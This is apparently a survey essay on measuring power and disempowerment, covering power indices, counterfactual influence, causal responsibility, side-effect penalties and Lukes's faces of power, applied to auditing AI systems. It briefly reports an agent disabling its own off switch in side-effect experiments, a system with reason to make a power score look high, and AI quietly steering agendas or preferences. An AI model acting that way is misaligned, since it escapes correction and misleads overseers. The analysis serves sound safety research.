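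Using the score only for measurement is safer. An auditor who calculated it for the two deceived people would correctly find that each has a 3 in 4 chance of success, without giving anyone a reason to deceive them. For the boxes of switches, she would correctly find that the human had gained power, but she would need a separate measure of the robot's power to notice that the robot had gained more. Heitzig and Potham also describe an intermediate use, in which an AI system pursues some other objective but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power. This rule would remove the incentive to keep raising the score. However, the system would still have a reason to make the score look high enough, and sometimes no available action would satisfy the rule.

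### A remote control without labels

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a formal measure of this kind overstates people's power if it assumes they choose perfectly. If an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell them what the buttons do, they aren't particularly empowered, yet such a measure would rate them as almost omnipotent.

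Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case well if the model specifies what the person knows. Suppose the remote control has 1,000 buttons and each achieves a different goal. Someone who knows what every button does has about 10 bits of power. Someone who has to press one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving each goal, which gives log₂(1,000 × (1/1,000)²), or about −10 bits. Heitzig and Potham discuss a version with two buttons and two tasks. Labelled buttons give a careful person 1 bit, and unlabelled ones give −1. If the robot does one of the tasks without asking, the person has 0 bits, so by this measure unlabelled buttons leave the person with less power than no buttons.

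The measure also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose a person picks the right one of two options 95 percent of the time and, following a standard formula for imperfect choice, makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. The measure gives them 1.6 bits with four options, 2.3 bits with nineteen and only 1.4 bits with a hundred. Asking for confirmation can help. If a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, asking them to confirm it once raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. With the same numbers, the 2025 paper recommended asking twice, because it did not discount the time taken by the first round. Small details of the formula can therefore change what an AI system would do.

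But someone has to find out what people know. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model assumes that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. They say this assumption isn't meant to be realistic and that its purpose is to give the robot a reason to make promises. In an audit, it would understate the power of people who rightly trust their assistant. People may also know the immediate effect of an action without knowing its later consequences. A finance minister may know which action lowers taxes without knowing which, if any, would prevent a recession. If the list of goals includes lower taxes but not avoiding recessions, her score will be too high.

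### When the goals or the model are wrong

Because all goals count equally, the score depends on how finely the list divides them. Suppose a man can either take a job or stay at home to raise his children, and is certain to succeed at whichever he chooses. His score is 1 bit, and it falls to 0 if he loses the chance of a job. Now suppose the list divides staying at home into seven goals, one for each colour he could paint the front door. His score starts at 3 bits, and losing the chance of a job lowers it by only 0.19 bits. Losing the ability to achieve a goal that isn't on the list doesn't change the score, so if voting were not listed, abolishing it would have no effect.

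Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen list of goals could distort the results and that someone could manipulate the list. They suggest making every state of the world a goal, which avoids the need for a list. But the score would then depend on how the model divides the world into states, which is also a weakness of POWER. Another option is to give more plausible goals more weight, which requires a judgment about what people might want. Writers on the capability approach have the same difficulty. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion.

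The result also depends on how specific the goals are. In the LessWrong post, an artist is empowered if she can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting current AI systems for pictures is more like curating. An image generator makes almost anyone powerful if the listed goal is "a beautiful picture", but it may help much less if the goal is "exactly the picture I have in mind".

Errors in the model of human behaviour can be just as large. If the model gives people a 90 percent chance of attaining each of 16 goals and the real chance is 50 percent, the score will be 3.7 bits instead of 2. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, and a company selling an AI system would have little reason to correct a model that overstated its customers' power. Even with an accurate model, the score would not show that an AI system had changed what people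 want, because it covers the goals they might have, regardless of which ones they pursue.

People's real abilities can be tested, at least in part. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered and checking how well they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending human overseers some AI decisions that they ought to reject, to see whether they are just rubber-stamping. If overseers were modelled as stopping nine bad decisions in ten but stopped only three, everyone who relied on them would have less power than the model indicated. A reply to the post points out that such tests mostly catch the failures testers expect. They could also miss cases where an overseer spots the problem but says nothing for fear of legal liability.

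## How much would outcomes change if the agent were absent?

An agent's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens with the agent and what would have happened under a stated alternative. Suppose human overseers stop three of every ten bad decisions that an AI system proposes. They make a difference to those three compared with having no check, but no difference compared with a simple program that would have caught the same three. We can often observe what happened with the agent, but we have to estimate what would have happened without it.

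### Dahl's difference

Dahl's 1957 measure of power-over is a difference of this kind. With w for A's attempt and x for B's response, it is

M = P(B does x if A does w) − P(B does x if A does not do w).

In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 40 percent chance of voting for higher taxes if the President appeals for them on television, and a 10 percent chance if he does not. M is then 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3.

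M depends on the means A uses. Dahl imagines asking a student, Jones, to read a book over the holidays. If Jones has a 1 percent chance of reading it whether or not Dahl asks, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 percent, M is 0.98. Measuring an agent's power therefore requires finding its most effective means, which it may never have used.

M can also be negative. Dahl's example is a father whose son would normally stay at home on Saturday morning, but always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. M is then −1. If the boy is simply contrary, the father could keep him at home by telling him to go swimming. So a large negative M may mean that the agent has influence it has not yet learned to control.

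A record of successes can make the wrong person look powerful. Dahl describes a company whose top officials comply immediately whenever the president announces a new policy. But investigation shows that the head of sales had first proposed every one of these policies to the president.

Dahl and two colleagues had a similar problem when they ranked 34 senators. Ideally, they would have known how often the Senate passed a bill when a given senator worked for it (p₁), worked against it (p₂) or did nothing (p₃). His power to promote bills would be p₁ − p₃, and his power to block them p₃ − p₂. No systematic record showed what senators did before a vote, so nobody knew p₃. But the two differences add up to p₁ − p₂, which doesn't depend on p₃.

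Subtracting the passage rate of bills a senator works against from that of bills he works for gives a convenient score, but it loses information. Suppose the Senate passes 70 percent of the bills that one senator works for, 70 percent of those he ignores and 30 percent of those he works against. For a second senator, the rates are 70, 30 and 30 percent. Both score 0.4, although the first can only block bills and the second can only promote them.

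Dahl and his colleagues relied on recorded votes and compared the senators in pairs. Roughly, George ranked above Knowland if a bill was more likely to pass with George for it and Knowland against it than the other way round. A "chameleon" who always guessed the majority correctly and voted with it would get a perfect score on p₁ − p₂. Similarly, if Hoey had been what Dahl calls a "satellite" and copied George on every vote, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

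An AI adviser could be a chameleon too. Suppose officials in a ministry follow 95 percent of its recommendations. The ministry could hide a random half of the recommendations and check how often the officials still do what the system recommended. If they do so 93 percent of the time, M is 0.02. This test could understate the system's influence, because officials who have worked with it for years may have learned to make the choices it would recommend.

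### A vote that never mattered

Voting rules allow an exact calculation because they fix the outcome for every combination of votes. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community had six members. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes when the Council used weighted voting.

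Luxembourg held 5.9 percent of the votes, but its vote could never change the result. It would have mattered only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, one short of the quota. Every other member had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose published in 1946 and John Banzhaf rediscovered in the 1960s, counts how often a member is decisive. A member is decisive when the proposal passes if that member votes for it and fails otherwise. The other five members can vote in 32 ways. Germany is decisive when the supporters among them have between 8 and 11 votes. Leaving Luxembourg aside, this happens in five ways:

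- France and Italy are in favour (8 votes);
- France, Italy and one of the two middle-sized countries are in favour (10 votes, two ways);
- one of France and Italy and both middle-sized countries are in favour (8 votes, two ways).

Luxembourg can vote either way in each case, which doubles the count to ten. Belgium is decisive when the Netherlands and exactly two large countries are in favour. This happens in three ways, or six counting both of Luxembourg's possible votes. The total for all members is 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 0, or 42. A country's Banzhaf share is its count divided by 42.

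| | Share of votes (percent) | Times decisive, out of 32 | Banzhaf share (percent) | Shapley–Shubik share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 23.5 | 10 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8 | 6 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Luxembourg | 5.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the index shown in the last column. It is each member's chance of being the one who brings the total to at least 12 when members join the supporters one at a time in a random order.

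The count of decisive votes is another form of Dahl's M. If everyone else votes at random, a proposal has a 37.5 percent chance of passing when Germany supports it and a 6.25 percent chance when Germany opposes it. The difference is 31.25 percentage points, or 10 in 32.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) disputes the textbook claim that the country was powerless. When the Council used weighted voting without a Commission proposal, a measure needed 12 votes and the approval of at least four members. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg was decisive in only this one of the 32 possible combinations of the other five members' votes, which raises its Banzhaf share to 2.4 percent.

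Luxembourg could also gain influence by joining a bloc. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast all five of their votes together, Luxembourg would be decisive 18.75 percent of the time, even on Commission proposals. That is the probability that its two partners disagree (1/2) and exactly two of the three large countries are in favour (3/8).

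Belgium's chance of being decisive would also be 18.75 percent, the same as before. But its Banzhaf share would fall from 14.3 to 11.1 percent, because Luxembourg and the large countries would be decisive more often. A fall in a country's Banzhaf share therefore doesn't always mean that the country has lost power.

Both indices are calculated from the voting rules alone, so they ignore persuasion and which governments tend to agree. After France began boycotting the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired talks and proposed a compromise. Neither index measures this influence, which did not come from Luxembourg's one vote out of 17.

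### Ten copies of one system

Suppose ten copies of an AI system monitor a power station, and a command from any one of them will shut it down. They all detect a fault and send the command. The station would still have shut down if any nine copies had been absent, but it would have kept running without all ten. If we measured each copy's influence by removing it alone and added up the results, we would get zero, even though the copies together caused the shutdown.

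The opposite error occurs if the station shuts down only when all ten copies agree. Removing any one of them would then prevent the shutdown, so adding up their separate influences gives ten shutdowns when only one occurred.

These sums use what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a looser definition in 2001. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B would depend on A after some change in the other circumstances. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, but the looser definition counts it as a cause because whether the bottle broke would have depended on her throw if Billy had not thrown. Further conditions rule out Billy's throw as a cause,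 since his rock never hit the bottle.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this definition into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1. Suzy's degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. In the first power station, nine other copies would have to stay silent before the shutdown depended on the tenth, so each copy has a degree of 1/10.

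| Commands needed, if all ten copies send one | Effect of removing one copy | Degree of responsibility of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1/10 |
| 6 | None | 1/5 |
| 9 | None | 1/2 |
| 10 | No shutdown | 1 |

These degrees add up to 1 in the first row and 10 in the last, so they are not shares of the credit. The Shapley–Shubik index is better for dividing up the group's influence, because it would give each copy a tenth in every row, while the degree of responsibility is better for measuring how close one copy came to making the difference.

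But neither number reflects the complete control that the ten copies had jointly. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) comes closer, with a revised definition that lets us hold other circumstances fixed as they actually were but not imagine them otherwise. If one command is enough for a shutdown, then under this definition all ten copies together are the cause, and each copy is only part of it.

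The earlier definition doesn't extend easily to groups. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) extends the degree of responsibility to causes with several parts, but gives a group a score of 0 if a smaller part of the group is already a cause. Under the earlier definition, each copy is a cause by itself, so the group of ten copies would score 0.

Halpern's revision also gives odd results. Suppose the first copy decides and the other nine immediately imitate it. Stopping the first would prevent the shutdown, so it is the only cause, and the imitators are not even part of a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a similar result, in which Halpern's theory makes a gang leader the only cause of a victim's death. Singling out the first copy seems right for someone deciding which copy to switch off. But the nine imitators could still shut down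 the station if another copy took the lead, so they have more power than the definition implies.

Whether ten copies count as ten agents or one depends on the causal model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that under his approach A may be a cause of B in one model but not in a closely related one. If each copy has its own switch, it makes sense to give each its own variable. If the developer can withdraw all ten with one command, we could use a single variable for the whole system, which would then have a degree of responsibility of 1.

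Whether an AI system appears to have any influence can depend on whether we assess it alone or together with similar systems. Suppose five companies sell software that screens job applicants, and all five products reject anyone with a two-year gap in their career. If one company withdrew its product, its customers would switch to another and still reject the same people. If all five products disappeared, employers would interview 30 percent of these applicants. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its product made no difference to who got an interview, even though the five together lower these applicants' chance of getting one by 30 percentage points.

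An audit of one product at a time would miss this influence completely. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about the combined effect of all AI systems, so assessing it requires treating them as one unit. Narrower units are still useful for deciding what to do, because a regulator can much more easily order one company to withdraw its product than remove every AI system from the economy.

### Absent since when?

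An analyst who has chosen the unit still has to specify when it disappears and what happens instead. AI researchers ran into this problem in the late 2010s while trying to build agents that would do a task without unnecessary side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no incentive to go around a vase in its path.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward. The penalty depends on two separate choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. Their own measure of deviation, relative reachability, is

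d = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0),

where R(x, s) is how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. In the simplest version R is 1 if the agent can get there for certain and 0 if it can't. Consider a world with three vases that the agent can break but not mend, which has eight states. All eight are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four states within reach, a penalty of 4/8, and breaking all three leaves one, a penalty of 7/8. An earlier measure asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so the penalty was 1 in both cases.

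The other measure, attainable utility preservation, came from Turner and colleagues. It uses goals instead of states, penalizing the average change in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent that kept its ability to pursue random goals would also keep its ability to pursue the right one. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent could disable its own off switch. When they compared the agent's actions with doing nothing throughout, the agent disabled the switch under versions of both measures that counted only losses, but not under versions that also counted gains.

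Their test worlds also show how much depends on the baseline. Two of them can be combined into one example, in which a conveyor belt carries a vase and a plate of sushi. The vase will fall off the end and break, and a customer at the end will eat the sushi. The robot's task is to take the vase off the belt.

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began, with the vase intact and the sushi uneaten.
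- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never done anything, with the vase broken and the sushi eaten.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and includes the delayed effects of both.

For simplicity, let the penalty be 1 for each object whose fate differs from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 1 each time an action changes what will happen to an object.

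| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase, then stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saves the vase and takes the sushi away | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot does best by stopping the customer from eating, because it is penalised for any change, even one it didn't cause. With the inaction baseline, it does best by collecting its reward for saving the vase and then letting it break. Only the stepwise baseline favours saving the vase and leaving everything else alone.

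Krakovna and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained simple agents in separate sushi and vase worlds. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty led agents to put the vase back. Some versions that counted only irreversible losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, agents neither took the sushi nor put the vase back.

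The stepwise baseline can still go wrong when doing nothing is dangerous. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash and spill any coffee inside. The car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the coffee by driving badly. Krakovna and colleagues suggested "following the road" as a better baseline, but noted that such a default is hard to define for every task.

Later work made the methods more practical but did not remove the need for these choices. Turner's 2022 thesis showed that attainable utility preservation could also work in much more complex simulated worlds without making the agent worse at its task. He also recast the problem as a game in which a human reveals the real objective only after the AI system has begun to act, so the system tries to stay able to achieve any of the plausible objectives. In 2020, Krakovna and several co-authors similarly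 rewarded agents for remaining able to do future tasks. They found that this again gave agents a reason to interfere with other people's actions, so they reintroduced a do-nothing baseline to prevent it.

Anyone measuring an AI system's influence has to choose what to compare current outcomes with. Suppose doctors in a region diagnosed 90 percent of cases correctly before their hospitals introduced an AI system. Ten years later, with the system's help, they diagnose 95 percent correctly. Compared with the starting state, the system has added 5 percentage points. If the doctors would have reached 93 percent had the system never been introduced, it has added only 2 points. But if the doctors are out of practice and would now manage only 70 percent without it, switching it off today would lower accuracy by 25 points.

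All three figures could be correct. The second is the best guide to whether the hospitals were right to adopt the system, and the third to the power of whoever can switch it off. The third figure has grown because the doctors' own skills have declined.

A stepwise comparison can miss the total effect of slow change, because each change becomes part of the next baseline. If a system took over another 1 percent of a ministry's decisions each month, it would be making 96 percent of them after eight years, but every monthly report would show a change of only one percentage point.

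### Luck, accidents and ability

An agent that usually gets what it wants may have very little influence. The political philosopher Brian Barry asked in a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He divided an actor's success, meaning the chance of getting the outcome it wants, into two parts:

success = luck + decisiveness.

Luck is the chance of getting the outcome without trying, and decisiveness is the difference that trying makes. Suppose a pensioner likes 80 percent of her parliament's decisions and could raise this to 81 percent by writing to its members. A minister with unpopular views would get her way 10 percent of the time if she did nothing, and gets it 60 percent of the time by trying. The pensioner is more successful, but her decisiveness is only 1 percentage point, compared with 50 for the minister.

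In the Council of Ministers, if all six members voted at random, the result would match Germany's vote about 66 percent of the time and Luxembourg's 50 percent of the time. Luxembourg's matches would be pure luck, because its vote could never change the result. If the three large countries had always agreed with one another and with Luxembourg, Luxembourg would have got its way on every Commission proposal without ever being decisive.

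Someone who cares only about results may reasonably prefer luck to power. But a person who is merely lucky stops getting what they want when their preferences change. If AI systems ran an economy exactly as its citizens liked, surveys might find that nearly everyone was satisfied. To find out whether the citizens had any power, researchers would have to ask what would happen if they wanted something else.

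Conversely, people can change history without having much power. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the Archduke. If the First World War would not have broken out that summer without the assassination, the driver's counterfactual influence was very large. But he did not have the power to start a world war, because he didn't know what the turn would lead to and could not have produced the same result on purpose.

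The philosopher Peter Morriss argued in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that power is an ability, something an agent could do if it chose to. On this view, an agent's resources and the effects it has caused may be evidence of its power, but they don't measure it.

Accidents can also be evidence of power. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crash showed that anyone who controlled the company's updates could do the same deliberately, whereas the driver's wrong turn showed no such ability.

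Comparing outcomes with and without an agent can also completely miss an ability the agent has. Suppose an AI system sets the price of electricity in a region and can choose any price from €80 to €120 per megawatt-hour. If it chooses €100, and the price would also have been €100 without it, its counterfactual influence on the price is zero, even though it can set the price anywhere within a €40 range.

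An auditor has to detect this control by comparing what would happen if the agent pursued different goals. She could instruct one copy of the system to push the price up and another to push it down, and see how far apart the results were. Doing this in a real market would be expensive and possibly dangerous, so she would probably have to use a simulation. The simulation would have to include the customers, competitors and regulators who might resist, or it would exaggerate the system's power.

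## What do the three faces of power reveal that counting wins does not?

An auditor measuring an agent's influence must choose which outcomes to examine, such as votes or prices, and can easily overlook votes that never took place. American political scientists argued about this problem throughout the 1960s. The debate led to a scheme of three "faces", or dimensions, of power: winning open decisions, keeping issues off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that no conflict arises. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) reprints the 1974 essay that completed the scheme and adds Lukes's own criticisms of it.

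### Winning, excluding and shaping

In 1958 Dahl responded to two books that described American life as dominated by elites. He argued that such a claim needs a test. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group, and it must regularly get its way in a fair sample of key decisions on which it disagrees with other groups. He then applied this approach in New Haven by tallying successful proposals and vetoes.

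His colleague Nelson Polsby thought open conflict was the closest thing to an experiment on power. If a company wants a new road along the river, residents want it by the railway and the council builds it along the river, we can infer that it would probably have gone by the railway without the company. To show this kind of power, a researcher needs records of who proposed what, who objected and who won.

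Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that an agent also has power if it can limit public debate to issues that are harmless to it. They called the result nondecision-making. Opponents of a demand can stifle it before anyone voices it, stop it before it reaches the council, or wreck it when officials carry it out. The evidence would be grievances that never became political issues and the steps that kept them out. Bachrach and Baratz described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making appointments and setting up task forces. They thought that a researcher who could find no grievances had to presume that people agreed with the way things were.

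Lukes rejected that presumption. He argued that the most effective use of power is to stop people from having grievances. They may accept their position because they can't imagine another, see it as natural, or believe God ordained it. A tenant who has never heard that a city can limit rents may not resent a high rent. To show that an agent has shaped someone's wants, a researcher must give reasons to think the person would otherwise have wanted something else, and identify how the agent prevented this.

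| | What the agent does | Evidence | What a tally of wins shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning decisions | Overcomes open opposition | Proposals, objections and results | The agent's wins |
| Controlling the agenda | Keeps a grievance from becoming an issue | Complaints outside politics, and how they were kept there | Nothing |
| Shaping wants | Keeps the grievance from forming | What similar people want without the agent's influence, and how it influenced the others | Nothing, or wins for the people it influenced |

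### Dirty air in two steel towns

The best-known attempt to study an absent issue is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equal levels of pollution. East Chicago passed a local law against pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

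US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson inferred that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for years, because people anticipated the company's reaction. When activists did raise it, company executives agreed that it was terrible and did nothing. One activist thought a fight might have achieved something. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government might intervene. Crenson argued that US Steel influenced the content of the pollution ordinance without taking any action on it. The company would have scored zero on a count of successful proposals and vetoes.

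But Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. Party machines dealt in favours to particular people, while clean air gives everyone a small benefit, so Gary's politicians might have ignored pollution whatever US Steel wanted. Because the cities differed in both party organisation and US Steel's influence, comparing them cannot separate the two explanations.

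Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to be less of a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally hindered the issue too, but they helped it where industry seemed powerful, apparently because they hoped to trade with industry for influence. If that pattern held in Gary, the party should have made an ordinance more likely, which favours the explanation based on US Steel.

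The risk of losing jobs is a harder problem. Lukes finds it obvious that Gary's citizens would rather not have been poisoned, provided that cleaner air would not have meant more unemployment. A steelworker who expected to lose his job if the air was cleaned up might have preferred the smoke. His silence would then reflect a real preference, although the company's ability to impose that choice on him would still be a form of power. Cities with powerful industries probably also depend on them more for work, so the 51-city comparison doesn't remove this difficulty. The thirteen years between the ordinances are a poor estimate of how long US Steel delayed Gary's, even if the company caused much of the delay.

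Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business development tended to neglect air pollution. An agent could therefore keep an issue off the agenda by promoting a different one, and a researcher who scored each issue separately would miss this.

John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, studied a poor Appalachian coal valley in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). A British-owned company held much of the land, yet residents rarely challenged it. Gaventa argued that repeated defeats had taught people not to fight, and that many eventually stopped seeing their situation as changeable. If so, a researcher who arrived after the last defeat would find no conflicts to count. In a recent preface to his book, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes similarly suggests that censorship may first make people watch what they say, and that they may later come to believe in the limits.

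### Can anyone observe what did not happen?

Polsby objected that for every event there are infinitely many others that did not happen, and that an outsider who decides which of these matter will bias the results. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and we may be unable to tell which.

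*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz more narrowly, for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Suppose a mayor hides a petition in a drawer, and a petition in another town fails because an old rule requires 5,000 signatures. Neither petition succeeds, but replacing the mayor would help only in the first town.

Lukes replies that power may have been exercised even if this is hard to prove. He also thinks a failure to act can have definite consequences. Crenson's study suggests answering Polsby by looking for events that did happen in similar places. Because East Chicago passed an ordinance, an earlier ordinance in Gary is a much better candidate than an arbitrary alternative. Wolfinger's objection is harder to meet, because no two cities differ only in the power of one company.

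Another method is to watch what people do when control weakens or they get a chance to escape it. Lukes cites how Czechs reacted when the state relaxed its control in 1968. He also discusses the Indian caste system, which outsiders often took for a consensus. Lower castes that grew richer frequently adopted Brahmin customs, although this was forbidden in theory, and many Untouchables converted to religions that proclaimed equality. The conversions are the better evidence, since someone who tries to climb a hierarchy may still accept it. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive.

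The anthropologist James Scott objected that the powerless are seldom fooled. Slaves and serfs flattered their masters in public but mocked them in private, so what looked like consent was often prudence. Lukes answers that most of Scott's evidence comes from openly coercive societies, where we would least expect real consent. Both could be right about different cases. A researcher should at least compare what people say in public with what they say anonymously before concluding that they have changed their minds. Employees who praise their company's AI system in a signed survey might answer differently in an anonymous one.

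### Who decides what people really want?

In 1974 Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Applying this definition when B is content requires a claim about B's "real" interests. Polsby had already objected that an analyst who assigns such interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with her, and communist governments gave people good reason to worry about this.

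Lukes replied that B, not A or the analyst, must identify B's interests, and must be able to do so in conditions of relative autonomy, independently of A's power. This stops the analyst from substituting their own preferences for B's, but it leaves open which influences have to be absent. Everyone gets their tastes and beliefs partly from parents, schools and friends. By 2005 Lukes thought there were several defensible accounts of people's interests, including Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities approach, and no neutral way to choose among them.

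One can avoid part of this dispute by asking separately whether an agent changed what people want and whether the change was bad for them. The first is a factual question that a good comparison may answer, while the second requires a judgment about people's interests. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking has changed what the patient wants, but few people would say she has disempowered him. Lukes was undecided about whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because it makes people think something they would not otherwise have thought, but they decide for themselves to accept the reasons.

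Morriss's view that power is an ability led to a different criticism, that theorists had confused power with its exercise. This applies equally to Dahl's tally and Lukes's 1974 definition, and Lukes accepted it. In 2005 he called his old definition a mistake, because an agent may never need to use its power and can also be powerful by advancing other people's interests. He now regards domination, the subject of his essay, as only one kind of power. He also admits that he had treated each person's interests as a single thing, although a steelworker, for example, can have an interest in both clean air and his wages.

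### Power without property

An AI system can control an agenda while owning nothing and having no vote. Suppose residents send a city council 200 petitions a year. The council has time for ten, and an AI system chooses which ten it hears. Councillors debate all ten and decide each one freely, so if we count only wins, they appear to have all the power.

Suppose that 30 of the 200 petitions concern rents, and the system selects none of them. A random selection would include 1.5 of them on average, but none about 19 percent of the time, so one year without a rent petition proves little. Three such years in a row would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Even this would show only that the selection was not random. To find out whether the system has changed the agenda, the council could let a few members read all 200 petitions and make their own list before seeing the system's.

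An agent can control an agenda by overloading it as well as by hiding petitions. In his preface, Lukes describes how the second Trump administration kept opponents from focusing on anything by doing many things at once. In the example, a system that could write plausible petitions might add 1,800 of its own. If the council then chose ten at random, the expected number about rents would fall from 1.5 to 0.15, even though every original petition would still be in the pile.

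A system that answers questions can also affect what people want. If thousands of tenants ask it why their rents are high, it can mention planning law, interest rates or landlords' profits, and each explanation suggests a different demand. The system can have this effect without saying anything false or having a plan, since its training data could lead it to favour one explanation.

Lukes would probably not call this the system's power. In the preface he declines to predict how AI will affect the way we think about power, and writes that we attribute social power to human agents, not to machines or algorithms. He cites the argument that large models are a way of organising human knowledge and lack goals of their own. That argument seems weaker for systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Residents lose the same influence over the agenda whether we attribute the power to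 the system or to the company that runs it, but the attribution matters more for deciding whom to hold responsible.

### Is prediction a fourth face?

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) proposes that AI has created a fourth face of power, pre-emptive power, which works by anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping outcomes in advance. AI systems forecast events, rank the possible futures, prepare responses and sometimes trigger them automatically. By the time a person makes a visible decision, many of the alternatives may be gone. The discussion paper offers no data.

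Many of its examples fit the older scheme. A system that decides which cases go to the top of an investigator's queue controls an agenda. One that decides which stories to amplify in a citizen's feed may control an agenda and shape what the citizen wants. Tumin and Edelmann stress that AI does these things faster and on a larger scale than people can, but greater speed and scale do not make agenda-setting a different kind of power. The label is not new either. Anderson notes in *Dimensions of power* that earlier scholars had already identified a fourth dimension, which they saw as a web of relations that supports society.

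The strongest candidate for something new is a case where nobody yet has a grievance. Suppose a landlord's AI system predicts in March that three tenants will start a rent protest in May. The landlord offers each of them a cheaper flat in another town, and they accept. The landlord has not won an open conflict, suppressed a complaint or changed what the tenants want. Bachrach and Baratz would have had trouble with this case because they required a grievance. But Lukes's broader view seems to cover it, because that view includes potential issues that never arise.

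Pre-emption is therefore probably better understood as a method than as a separate face of power. It differs from the Gary case in that the stronger side anticipates the weaker, rather than the reverse, and the weaker side may never find out.

It also requires different evidence. An auditor would need the system's forecasts and the rules for acting on them. Suppose the landlord makes an offer whenever the predicted chance of protest is at least 70 percent. Tenants who score 69 and 71 percent should be nearly alike apart from the offer. If 65 percent of those just below the cutoff protested but only 20 percent of those just above it did, the offers reduced the protest rate near the cutoff by about 45 percentage points. The same method could show that a hospital's early warnings save lives, so a large effect does not by itself mean that people have lost power.

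### When the goals themselves have changed

Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents want a park on an empty site and 40 percent want a car park. Over three years, most residents use an AI assistant that often brings up the shortage of parking. Support for the car park rises to 70 percent, and the council builds it.

A tally of wins shows the majority getting its way. Satisfaction looks higher, since 70 percent now approve of the result, while only 60 percent would have approved of a park before. Heitzig and Potham's measure of people's power shows no change, because the residents could still have obtained either outcome by voting for it. Any measure that takes people's goals as given will miss a change in those goals.

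Researchers can detect the change by comparing how residents' preferences shifted after they used the assistant with how preferences shifted in a similar group that did not use it. If support for a park fell from 60 to 30 percent in this town, and from 60 to 56 percent in a similar town without the assistant, the estimated effect is a fall of 26 percentage points. The comparison is necessary because opinions could also change for other reasons, such as more people buying cars.

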